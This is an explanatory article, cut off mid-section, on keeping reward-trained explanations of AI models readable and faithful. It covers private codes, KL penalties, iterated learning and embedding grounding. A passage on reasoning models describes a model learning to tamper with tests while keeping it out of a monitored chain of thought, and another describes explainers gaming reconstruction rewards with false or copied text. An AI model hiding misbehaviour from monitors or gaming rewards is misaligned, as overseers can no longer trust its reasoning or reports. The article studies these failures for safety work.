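# Keeping learned explanations of AI models readable and useful

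## Why a trained explanation can stop meaning what it says

A learned explanation is text that a trained AI system writes about what an AI model is computing or is going to do. Researchers build such systems because large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are hard to inspect directly. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers of arithmetic to produce the next word. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation. It holds much of what the model has picked up so far and some of what it may write next, but in a form people can't read, thousands of decimals. A paragraph of English would be much easier to use for an auditor who wants to know why a model gave a strange answer.

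The model under study is the target model, and the system that writes about it is the explainer. Sometimes they are the same model. Developers can train an explainer in two broad ways. In supervised training, they collect inputs with the outputs they want and adjust the explainer until it reproduces those outputs. This requires a set of correct explanations, which nobody has for activations. In reinforcement learning, developers supply only a rule that gives each output a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

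For explanations, the scoring rule usually involves a second model, the receiver. The receiver gets the explainer's text and has to use it for a task that requires information about the target model, and the reward measures how well it succeeds. In a natural language autoencoder, a recent design from the AI company Anthropic, the receiver has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. This scales well because no human has to grade anything. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method, notes that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation.

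### The relabelling argument

The gap is easiest to see in a system much simpler than a language model. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), a sender network and a receiver network each received the same two photographs. Only the sender's input marked which one was the target, and the sender could transmit one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. Both networks earned 1 if the receiver picked the target and 0 otherwise. The symbols had no meaning before training. After training, the pairs succeeded in 99 to 100% of games, but their symbols matched human categories only loosely. In the best run, 46% of the objects belonged to the most common category for their symbol, compared with about 19% under random assignment. One type of sender used only two of 100 symbols, roughly for living and non-living things, and still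 reached 99%.

Game theorists call this setup a Lewis signalling game, after the philosopher David Lewis. Such games typically have many stable solutions because the reward has a symmetry. The explainer *E* turns the target model's state *h* into a text *E(h)*, the receiver *R* turns that text into a guess *R(E(h))*, and the reward depends on how well the guess fits *h*. Suppose the explainer now swaps its texts using any one-to-one rule π, and the receiver undoes the swap before guessing. The guess is then *R*(π⁻¹(π(*E(h)*))), which equals *R(E(h))*. The reward is therefore unchanged for every state, whatever the new texts mean in English.

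Suppose a target model handles requests at an online shop and has four equally common internal states, in which it is about to approve a request, refuse it, ask a question, or transfer the customer to a person. The explainer writes one word for each state, choosing from "approve", "refuse", "ask" and "transfer". There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the words with the states one to one. All 24 score 100% if the receiver has learned the same pairing, but only one uses the words in their usual sense.

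| Code | Receiver trained on this code | Outside reader who knows English |
|---|---|---|
| Each word for its own state | 100% | 100% |
| "approve" and "refuse" swapped | 100% | 50% |
| All four words moved along by one | 100% | 0% |
| "approve" for both approving and refusing | 75% | 75% |

If training picked one of the 24 codes at random, an outside reader would be right 25% of the time on average, the same as by guessing. Nine of the codes would mislead that reader every time. The six codes that swap only two words are arguably worse for an auditor, who would find no error in a spot check of the other two.

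A code that uses one word for two states, as in the last row of the table, can never score above 75%. The reward therefore pushes the explainer to keep states distinct. As a result, the swapped code scores higher than the merged one, although the merged one serves the outside reader better.

Which code a training run reaches depends on where the run starts. If both networks begin with ordinary English, an explainer that starts writing "refuse" for approvals loses reward until the receiver has adjusted, which should keep the pair close to ordinary English. This pressure is probably weaker for words that have little effect on reward, where the two networks can shift together in small steps. The evidence so far is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code in their large autoencoders, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced the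 receiver's accuracy only slightly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) built a small synthetic version of the same design and found private codes, wording that misleads an outsider but works for the receiver, in all five standard runs, even though those explainers had begun with supervised training on correct descriptions. A sensible start therefore lowers the risk, but nobody can yet say by how much.

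### Readable, usable and faithful

A receiver's success shows that the text carries information. People generally also want an explanation to be readable, usable and faithful, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. An explanation is readable when a person can understand it by taking its words in their ordinary sense. It is usable when an independent agent, one that did not train with the explainer, does better at a stated task with the explanation than without it. The task is often to predict what the target model will do, and an agent with that task is called a predictor. An explanation is faithful when its claims match what the target model computes.

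People can't read the crudest private codes at all. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker only on how often a listener picked the correct image from a pair. On difficult pairs, the listener trained with it was right 98% of the time, while human listeners were right only 50% of the time, which is chance.

Dingeto's codes are harder to spot because the text is grammatical English. The target model was a small network that had learned to continue template stories, and the explainer had to describe its activation partway through one. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explainer wrote that she was at the market carrying a mirror and would go on to paint. This text scored 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Dingeto then changed one word at a time and rescored the text, which showed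 that the score depended mainly on the false words. Changing "market", "mirror" and "paint" lowered it by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14, while changing the true word "Mia" lowered it by 0.01. "Paint" even filled a slot for an event that the story had not reached, so the activation could not have contained the answer. The result shows that a fluent explanation can score highly even when its content is false, but it comes from a toy setting with a closed vocabulary and is little evidence of how often large explainers do the same.

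Even a true sentence can have a private meaning. In a variant of the 2020 experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target image. For one pair of images, it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both. A human could only guess which image was the target, but the listener trained with the speaker picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the speaker and listener had settled on an additional meaning, perhaps a yellow hat or something as unrelated to the words as pixel brightness.

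The second case has no receiver and shows the opposite problem, in which people like the text but it has no connection with how the system decides. The case comes from research in the late 2010s on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross traffic and a river. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues aimed to explain a game-playing agent's moves "as if a human had performed the behavior". They asked 12 people to think aloud while they played, collected 225 pairs of actions and remarks, and generalised these into a grammar that could produce many more. They then trained a translation network to turn a game situation and a move into a sentence. A follow-up by Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, dropped the grammar. The game paused for ten seconds after each move so the player could explain it, and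 60 players supplied more than 2,000 explanations.

In the follow-up, 128 people watched clips of the agent and rated the generated rationales on confidence in the agent, human-likeness, justification and understandability. The generated rationales scored well above ones drawn at random from the players' remarks, but below the best human ones. One of the statements participants rated was that the rationale had helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. But the network that generated the rationales received only the state of the board, the move, and details such as the number of lives left. If a completely different agent had made the same move in the same position, the rationale would have been the same, so it could not contain any information about how the agent reached its decision. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that their rationales do not reveal the true decision process,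 but other people could mistake high ratings for understandability for evidence of faithfulness. The ratings also don't show whether the rationales were usable, since nobody had to predict the agent's next move.

The third case is an explanation that only repeats the model's answer. For example, when a model is about to choose option C in a medical quiz, the explanation might read "C is the best option here, so the model will choose C." This is readable, contains no false claims, and is usable for forecasting the model's choice. But it leaves out how the model reached C, so it doesn't help a predictor work out what the model would choose if the patient were forty years older. Calling an explanation "usable" therefore means little unless the task is specified.

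Training on reconstruction allows something similar. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that an explainer could satisfy the objective by copying out the passage that produced the activation. A receiver with an architecture similar to the target model's could in principle recompute the activation from that passage, but the auditor would get back text she already had. They did not find their explainers doing this wholesale, but some of their results suggest a partial shift toward it. On two tests, which asked whether the explanations revealed the method behind a mathematical answer or the historical period of a book, performance improved for the first 100 training steps and then declined, while the reward kept rising. They tentatively suggest that details useful for reconstruction replaced details useful to an auditor.

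Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify a state, and that a text can pass this test while wrongly describing what the state does. They compare this with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers suspected that the model first represented "Texas", so they suppressed that internal feature and put one for California in its place. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the explanation had been wrong, the intervention could have refuted it. A receiver that rebuilds activations doesn't provide such an independent check, because it learned what the words stand for from the explainer it is supposed to test.

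### What an engineer has to decide

The relabelling argument holds only if the explainer and receiver can change together and training rewards only the receiver's success. Each practical remedy removes one of these conditions.

Nothing pushes a network that starts from scratch toward English, so engineers usually give it a warm start, meaning supervised training on human-readable examples before the reward is introduced. They can also continue some supervised training alongside the communication game. When Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni had their sender alternate between the game and naming objects in photographs, it used the conventional name for the target in 47% of the relevant cases, compared with 1% by chance. People who saw only the sender's word picked the right image 68% of the time, even though most of those images showed nothing the sender had learned to name.

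The obvious thing to hold fixed during training is the receiver. In the online shop, a frozen receiver that knows the ordinary meanings leaves only one code with a score of 100%. With a larger vocabulary, how well this works depends on how the receiver responds to text it has never seen. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained a listener on correct descriptions of coloured shapes, then froze it and trained a speaker to help it pick one image out of three. With a vocabulary of 15 word pieces, the speaker still scored 80% with other listeners. With about 51,000, it scored 98% with the frozen listener but 37% with a new one, where chance is 33%. Only 1% of what it produced belonged to the vocabulary of shapes and colours. Most of these strings were new to the listener, but it gave confident answers to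 them anyway, and the speaker's training had found the strings that happened to produce the right answers.

Penalties can cover some of what the reward leaves out. The common one is a KL penalty, which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a reference language model. It discourages gibberish, but whether it also protects meaning depends on the reference. A reference trained only on general English gives "Mia is at the market" and "Mia is at the forest" about the same probability, so the penalty doesn't discourage the false word. A reference that also receives the activation gives some protection, to the extent that its own description was right to begin with. Engineers can also penalise false claims directly if they have some way to check them. Bazzani and Mossing did this with a language model as the judge, but explanations became vague and hedged when they applied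 the penalty throughout training, so they limited it to a short final phase.

Testing on held-out data, the standard check in machine learning, can miss this failure if the listener is the one used in training. Wang and colleagues' speaker still scored 94% with its training listener on games it had never seen, and the failure appeared only when they changed the listener. Changing the listener also revealed Dingeto's codes. With an independently trained receiver, the share of coded words that the reconstruction depended on fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23, while true claims kept their effect. Human readers are the better test when explanations are meant for people, but testing with them is slow and expensive. A separate model can stand in for them during development if someone has checked that its scores track theirs, as Lazaridou and colleagues did for a fixed listener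 in their image game.

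## Holding explanations to natural language during training

An engineer who trains an explainer on a reward can add terms or steps to the training, called regularisers, that keep its text close to ordinary language. It makes sense to try roughly the least demanding ones first, starting with a warm start and a KL penalty, then a reward for fluent text, then repeated rounds of imitation. Some of the most careful measurements come from small translation networks that researchers trained around 2020. These measurements remain useful because translations, unlike explanations of activations, can be compared with a correct version.

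### A warm start wears off

A warm start sets only the starting point for reward-driven training. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured how much of its effect survives that training. They set up a game in which one network translated a French sentence into English and a second translated that English into German. Each network had already learned its task from human translations of recorded talks, so the text passed between them started out as English.

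The researchers then trained the two networks together on captions of photographs, using only the French and German versions. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence. The second learned to produce that sentence from whatever English it received. The first network therefore acted as an explainer and the second as a receiver.

The photographs also had English captions, which the researchers kept out of training and used to measure drift. They scored both languages in BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. Joint training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5, but the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. When Lee and colleagues trained only the second network and froze the first so that its English could not drift, the German score still rose to 22.4, which was most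 of the gain from joint training.

In one run, the first network wrote "punk" instead of "child" for 15 of the 35 development sentences whose English caption contained "child". In the examples shown, the second network still correctly wrote "Kind", the German word for child. Nothing in the training data connected "punk" with children, so the two networks must have developed this private code during joint training, even though they had started from ordinary English.

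### What a KL penalty does

The next thing to add is a KL penalty, usually with a frozen copy of the explainer from the end of the warm start as the reference model. Let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the reference gives to a text *y*, *p*(*y*) the explainer's probability for the same text, and *r*(*y*) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

average over *p* of [ *r*(*y*) − β log( *p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*) ) ],

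where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

The best possible explainer has a simple form. Define a new distribution

*g*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) exp( *r*(*y*) / β ) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = β log( *g*(*y*) / *q*(*y*) ) + β log *Z*. If one substitutes this into the objective, *q* cancels, which leaves

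β log *Z* − β × average over *p* of log( *p*(*y*) / *g*(*y*) ).

The first term doesn't depend on the explainer. The second subtracts a divergence between *p* and *g*, which is zero when *p* equals *g* and positive otherwise. The optimal explainer therefore gives each text a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that a plain, accurate sentence earns a reward of 1.0. A garbled string and a fluent sentence whose words have taken on a private meaning each earn 1.5, because the receiver has learned to read extra details into them.

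| Text | Reference probability | Reward | Odds against the plain sentence at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Garbled string | 0.000001 | 1.5 | 0.0007 |
| Fluent sentence with a private meaning | 0.01 | 1.5 | 7.4 |

The additional reward of 0.5 multiplies a text's odds by exp(5), or about 148. The garbled string starts 200,000 to 1 behind the plain sentence, so it stays rare. The fluent sentence starts only 20 to 1 behind and ends up ahead by about 7 to 1. The penalty preserves a text's form better than its meaning because *q* depends only on the words, not on how the receiver interprets them.

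A larger β would help in this example. For values between about 0.04 and 0.17, the plain sentence scores higher than the garbled string but lower than the sentence with the private meaning. Above 0.17, it scores higher than both. But a β above 0.17 would also suppress a true and more informative description with a reference probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1.5, because the formula has no term that distinguishes such a description from the sentence with the private meaning.

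The protection against gibberish also has limits, because the table compares single strings and a receiver may respond to many garbled ones. If 10,000 garbled strings each had a probability of one in a million and a reward of 1.5, together they would be as common as the sentence with the private meaning. Wang and colleagues' experiment with a frozen listener suggests that such strings can be plentiful. However, real training stops well short of the optimum. An explainer has to produce a text by chance before the reward can reinforce it, so very rare strings may never appear unless training can approach them in small steps.

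The reference also has to stay fixed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model discussed below, gives a β of only 0.001 and a reference that the engineers replaced with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. If each round of training ran to its optimum, each would multiply the odds by the same factor, so four rounds would have the same effect as one round with a quarter of the β. With a β of 0.5 in the example above, the odds favor the plain sentence over the one with the private meaning by about 7 to 1 after the first round. The two are equally likely after the third, and after the fourth the odds favor the one with the private meaning by almost 3 to 1. A moving reference may suit a developer who wants the model to find new ways of solving problems, but it removes much of the protection for language.

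A badly chosen reference can do harm. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeated the translation game with a KL penalty towards a language model of photo captions. Both the English and the German scores were worse than with no penalty. The researchers point out that minimising this divergence means maximising both the average log-probability of the text under the reference and the entropy of the explainer, which is the variety of its output. They blamed the entropy term, and when they removed it, both scores were better than with no penalty. However, their reference was not given the French sentence, so the result may not apply to a frozen copy of the explainer, which receives the same input as the explainer.

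### Rewarding fluency and checking it against a picture

Without the entropy term, the penalty becomes a fluency reward, a bonus for text that a language model finds probable. Lee and colleagues had already tried this in 2019, together with a bonus for text that matched the photograph. With both in place, the reward for an English message *m* was

log *p*(German | *m*) + β₁ log *q*(*m*) + β₂ log *s*(image | *m*).

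Here *q* is a language model that receives only the English, and *s* comes from a separate network already trained to match captions with photographs. The researchers compared language models trained on Wikipedia text with ones trained on photo captions, and averaged three runs for each setting.

| Training | English BLEU (language kept) | German BLEU (task success) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 27.2 | 16.3 |
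| First network frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Task reward alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task and image | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Task and fluency (Wikipedia) | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Task, fluency (Wikipedia) and image | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| Task and fluency (captions) | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Task, fluency (captions) and image | 26.2 | 27.9 |

The fluency reward recovered most of the lost English score, but much of the recovery was in grammar. Lee and colleagues checked how often the first network produced a word that the human translation contained. With the fluency reward, the rate rose from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the" and from 22% to 55% for "to". The rates for nouns and verbs each rose by only one percentage point, and the rate for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket, the message became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which is nearly grammatical but leaves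 out the colour. The network also overused quotation marks, which are common in text collections but rare in captions. Swapped meanings like "punk" became less frequent but did not disappear.

When the researchers added the image reward, the adjective rate went back up to 33%, verbs rose from 18% to 26%, and the jacket was black again. They found no more swapped words. On its own, the image reward barely improved the English score, perhaps because a matching network can recognise a scene from the right nouns in any order. The fluency reward was still needed to keep the grammar correct.

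Images gave a modest improvement of between one and two BLEU points, about as much as the scores varied from run to run. The researchers found a statistically significant difference, but they tested it on sentences from one median run per method, which doesn't account for that variation. The stronger evidence is that the image reward helped with every language model they tried, and with the words that carry content.

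To train an explainer of activations, an engineer needs evidence about the target model that the explainer and receiver can't redefine between them, because there is no photograph to match. One candidate is the passage of text that produced the activation. Bazzani and Mossing's penalty on false claims is a similar approach that uses a language model as the judge.

Any learned judge has flaws, however, and a model trained against it for a long time tends to exploit them. When DeepSeek's engineers trained a model using another model's helpfulness scores, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. In the last stage of training, they used preference scores of this kind only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

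### Imitating in rounds

Seeded iterated learning leaves the reward alone and changes the training schedule. Lu and colleagues took the idea from research on how human languages stay regular as each generation learns from the one before. In the translation game, one cycle ran as follows:

1. Copy the current pair of networks, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher pair on the task for 4,000 steps, with no protection for its English.
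3. Have the teacher translate French sentences into English, always choosing the most probable next word.
4. Train the student's first network for 200 steps to reproduce these translations.
5. Freeze that network and train the student's second network for 300 steps to work with its English.

The student then becomes the starting point for the next cycle. The short imitation phase is supposed to act as a filter, because in 200 steps a network can pick up habits that recur across many sentences but has little chance to memorise odd ones. The evidence fits this account. After most imitation phases, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. When the researchers stopped the cycles partway and continued with the task reward alone, the English score immediately began to fall sharply.

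They compared the method with supervised self-play, which keeps the original human examples in the training throughout. Its loss is

task loss + α × supervised loss on the human examples.

The last column below comes from a picture test, in which a matching network had to use the English text to pick the right photograph out of 20 (chance accuracy is 5%).

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right picture |
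|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
| Task loss alone | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning kept the English score at its starting level and got the best German score. The English became more fluent but no more informative about the picture. Supervised self-play with α = 1 came close on the task and did slightly better on the picture test.

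Text with a good English score could also contain nonsense, especially around rare words. The network trained with seeded iterated learning described a man cooking burgers on a black grill as "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue". In a study with 22 people, participants who could see the French sentence preferred seeded iterated learning to the task loss alone in 88% of comparisons, and to the warm start in 60%. The preference over the warm start could easily be due to chance.

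The filter discourages irregular text, but a private code can be regular. If a teacher always writes "punk" for "child", the student has a simple rule to copy. Lu and colleagues discuss a related concern that, in theory, if each student starts from scratch, iterated learning ends in a language that doesn't depend on the original one. They therefore let each student continue from the previous one, which still retains English from the warm start. Resetting every student to the warm start would presumably keep the language closer to English, but when they tried this, the task score soon stopped improving.

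A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found weaknesses in both methods. In longer training runs, the network trained with supervised self-play kept its English until about 150,000 steps, then lost it suddenly. The collapse was reproducible, and a larger α only delayed it. It happened when the two parts of the loss began to push the network's weights in opposite directions, though the researchers don't claim to know the exact mechanism. Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but the resulting network gave real human translations a lower probability.

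Their combined method uses the human examples only while training the teacher:

- Teacher: task loss + α × supervised loss on the human examples
- Student: supervised loss on the teacher's translations

This version avoided the collapse and ended with the highest English score and similar task success. Supervised self-play still modelled human text better. When human examples were added to the student's phase instead, training became unstable and sensitive to the proportions of the mix.

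These networks were tiny by current standards, so their results are weak evidence of how a large explainer would behave. The collapse is still a reason to test the language throughout a run, because a check of supervised self-play at 100,000 steps would have found nothing wrong.

### Reasoning models and the choice of what to grade

Language drift returned on a much larger scale with reasoning models, which write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers reward these models mainly for correct answers, so training does little to keep the steps readable. A chain of thought is part of how the model solves the problem, not a report written afterwards, but people often read it as an explanation, for instance to check whether the model intended to cheat.

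DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, tended to switch between languages in the middle of its reasoning. The engineers responded with a language-consistency reward,

number of words in the target language / total number of words,

which they added directly to the rest of the reward. They tested its effect on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, which had received the same warm start as the full one. Without the language reward, consistency declined steadily over the course of training, much as in the translation game. With it, consistency remained stable. Maths performance was about the same and coding performance slightly worse, which DeepSeek accepted in return for text that people find easier to read.

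The loss of accuracy may be larger in other languages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that forcing models to reason in a chosen language through the prompt often made their answers less accurate. One possible reason is that some language mixing helps the model to reason. On a multilingual set of competition maths problems, *x1* (2026) found a net benefit of 0.85% among responses in which language mixing had increased and 0.11% among those in which it had decreased, though this difference is small and only a correlation.

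A model can also easily satisfy a word count without producing readable text. A reasoning chain of 50 English and 50 Chinese words scores 0.5 when the target is English, and adding 400 words of English padding would raise that to 0.9. *Think Natively* (2025) uses a stricter rule, which gives a response 0 if a language detector finds only the language of the question in both the reasoning and the answer, and −1 otherwise. Padding doesn't help under this rule, but a model can still benefit from fooling the detector. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model trained with a detector-based reward and a second reward from a stronger judge model. The trained model's reasoning was often poor text that mixed many Chinese and English words with apparently just enough of the target language to pass.

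Easy test questions can hide the problem. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models kept to the requested language less well on harder tasks, while other models stayed comparatively stable. Letting two of the reasoning models think in any language didn't reliably keep even their final answers in the requested one. On the hardest tasks, one of them fell below 90% consistency in six of eight languages, and the other in seven.

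Even a perfect detector would only identify the text's language. A chain of thought that used "punk" to mean "child" would still get the highest score, because "punk" is an English word.

OpenAI recommends keeping automated graders away from the reasoning text because of the risk that models evade monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the company's guidelines, dated 29 September 2026. If a grader reads the chain of thought and lowers the reward whenever a model writes that it will tamper with a test, the model can avoid the penalty either by not tampering or by tampering without writing about it. If training leads to the second behaviour, the tampering continues and a monitor reading the chain of thought can't detect it.

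It isn't clear how much damage a grader does in practice. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models, and argued that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, mostly agreed with the company's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. An accident like this is weaker evidence than a deliberate experiment, and it doesn't show what would happen if a developer used such graders heavily.

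Leaving the text ungraded doesn't guarantee that it stays informative either. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict relevant properties of an agent's behaviour, and reports that reinforcement learning at current scale does not appear to reduce it meaningfully. OpenAI still measures monitorability during training and again before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

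This doesn't contradict DeepSeek's finding that language consistency declines without a reward, because the two companies measured different things. A language model used as a monitor can read a mixture of Chinese and English, but a person who knows only one of them will struggle to follow it. A language reward therefore makes most sense when people have to read the text, especially if the loss in accuracy is as small as DeepSeek found. The case against grading the text is strongest when it serves as evidence of misbehaviour, since a model that has learned to leave something out may give no sign of the omission. A developer could probably reward the choice of language and leave the content ungraded. A reward that counts words in the target language doesn't depend on whether the text admits to cheating, so it should create little pressure to hide cheating.

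An explainer can't avoid this kind of grading, because the receiver has to read its text to produce a reward. Evidence that training hasn't influenced therefore has to come from a reader that the engineer keeps out of training.

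## Tying messages to words through shared embeddings

The methods described so far use an explainer that writes in words, and try to keep those words from changing meaning. Alternatively, the explainer can produce lists of numbers, with training that keeps each list close to the one representing a suitable human word or sentence. Researchers call such a list an embedding. Networks can learn embeddings of words, sentences and images from large amounts of data. Items with related meanings usually end up close together, so "refuse" lies nearer to "decline" than to "banana".

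The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries and |*a*| is the length of *a*. It equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To read a message, a person compares it with the embedding of every word on a list and takes the most similar one.

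Most experiments with this idea come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several small networks learn to play a game together and send each other messages. The messages describe what an agent observes in the game rather than a target model's activations, but the sending and receiving agents face much the same problem as an explainer and a receiver.

### One layer for naming and playing

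Lazaridou and colleagues used an early version of this idea in 2016, when they trained a sender on both the photograph game and object naming. In both tasks, the same layer first turned each photograph into an embedding of 50 numbers. In the game, further layers combined the embeddings of the two photographs and chose one of 100 symbols. In the naming task, an output layer gave a probability to each of 100 object names. Training on both tasks adjusted the shared layer, so whatever it learned about names was also available in the game.

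Success in the game still reached 100% with the naming task. The sender used 88 symbols, compared with 38 for the same type of sender without naming. The share of objects that belonged to the most common category for their symbol rose from 41% to 70%.

For the human check, the researchers trained the sender on a second set of images, cut from photographs of everyday scenes. They chose up to three pairs of images for each symbol, 298 in total, and replaced the symbol with the matching object name. For each pair, ten people picked the image that seemed more related to the word. Many of the words behind the 68% success rate mentioned earlier worked by association, since in 92% of the pairs none of the 100 names appeared in the descriptions other people had written of the images. For example, the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people chose the correct image. Eight of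 ten did so when it used "fence" for a patch of land.

The trained receiver succeeded almost every time, so the symbols must have carried information that people couldn't get from the words. The test was also easier than interpreting an explanation. Someone choosing between images of the sea and a car can use "dolphin" to pick the sea, but an auditor who reads "dolphin" in an explanation has no second image to compare and would probably conclude that the model had detected a dolphin.

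### A common code without human words

Another way to give messages a stable meaning is to tie them to what the sender observes. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, trained each agent to compress its view of the game into a short string of symbols from which a decoder could rebuild the view. If φ is the agent's internal summary of the image and φ̂ the rebuilt version, the loss is

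|φ − φ̂|².

The game reward trained the agents to act on messages, but it didn't reward them for choosing particular ones.

Agents coordinated well this way. In one game, two agents had to open a red door before a blue one. They earned an average reward of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.12 without messages and 0.17 when the game reward alone trained the messages. Adding a network that learned from the reward which messages to send lowered performance in two of the three games and left it about the same in the third.

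When the researchers grouped the messages by similarity, one group corresponded to moments when the red door was open. They could discover this only by comparing the messages with the game, because nothing connected the symbols to English. The relabelling argument applies here too, with the decoder in place of the receiver. Lin and colleagues note that different agents may even use different symbols for the same thing. Reconstruction therefore gives agents a common subject to communicate about, but a human reader would still need the symbols translated.

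### Pulling messages towards sentences

Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, supplied the connection with English through an additional loss. Their method, LangGround, works as follows:

1. Agents based on GPT-4 play the game through a text interface, and the researchers record each message together with the sender's observation and action.
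2. An embedding model turns each recorded message into 256 numbers.
3. Small agents learn the same game by reinforcement learning and send each other messages of 256 numbers.
4. To translate a message into English, the researchers look up the recorded sentence with the most similar embedding.

The loss in the third step is

*L* = *L*(game) + λ × sum of [1 − cos(*c*, *e*)],

where *c* is the agent's message, *e* is the embedding of what GPT-4 wrote in the same situation, and the sum runs over agents and time steps. If GPT-4 never encountered the situation, there is no target and only the game shapes the message. When λ was too large, the agents didn't learn to play well, and when it was too small, their messages didn't become similar to the sentences.

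Li and colleagues tested LangGround on a search game, in which three agents had to find a stationary target on a grid, and a rescue game, in which three specialists with different tools had to defuse bombs. The language loss didn't hurt performance. LangGround matched the best other methods in the search game and finished the rescue game in fewer steps than any of them. The researchers attribute part of this performance to the quality of the recorded games, since the loss also encouraged agents to act as GPT-4 had in those games.

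The method depends heavily on how many situations the recorded messages cover. On a larger grid, the researchers provided messages for only some situations and tested the agents on the others. The agents' messages had an average similarity to GPT-4's of 0.67 when the recorded messages covered three quarters of the situations, 0.30 when they covered half, and 0.19 when they covered a quarter.

High similarity also doesn't guarantee a correct translation. In another test, the researchers removed four target locations from training and checked what the agents sent when the target appeared there. The similarity was about 0.8 in all four cases. In the examples given, three translations named the right square. The fourth read "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture" when the target was at (1,1). Two sentences that differ in one digit have very similar embeddings, so a cosine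 loss hardly penalises the difference, even though it would send an agent looking for the target to the wrong place.

Li and colleagues tested the messages with a GPT-4 agent as a substitute for people. They put it in a team with two trained agents that it hadn't trained with. The table shows the average number of steps to finish, where lower is better.

| Team | Search, nearby squares visible | Search, own square only | Rescue |
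|---|---|---|---|
| Three LangGround agents | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| Three GPT-4 agents | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Two LangGround agents and GPT-4 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Two autoencoder agents and GPT-4 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Two agents without messages and GPT-4 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

The comparison with the autoencoder agents is the most informative, because those agents could also coordinate but their messages had no connection with English. LangGround was about two steps faster than these agents in both versions of the search game and three steps slower in the rescue game. Each result comes from only 24 episodes, and all three differences are within about 1.5 standard errors, so the experiment is weak evidence that an unfamiliar partner understood the messages.

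### Training agents to write descriptions

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had their agents send words instead of vectors. A set of rules wrote a correct description of any observation in a tiny language, for instance "Prey North". The agents learned to produce these descriptions with a captioning loss,

− sum over *k* of log *p*(*tₖ* | observation, earlier words),

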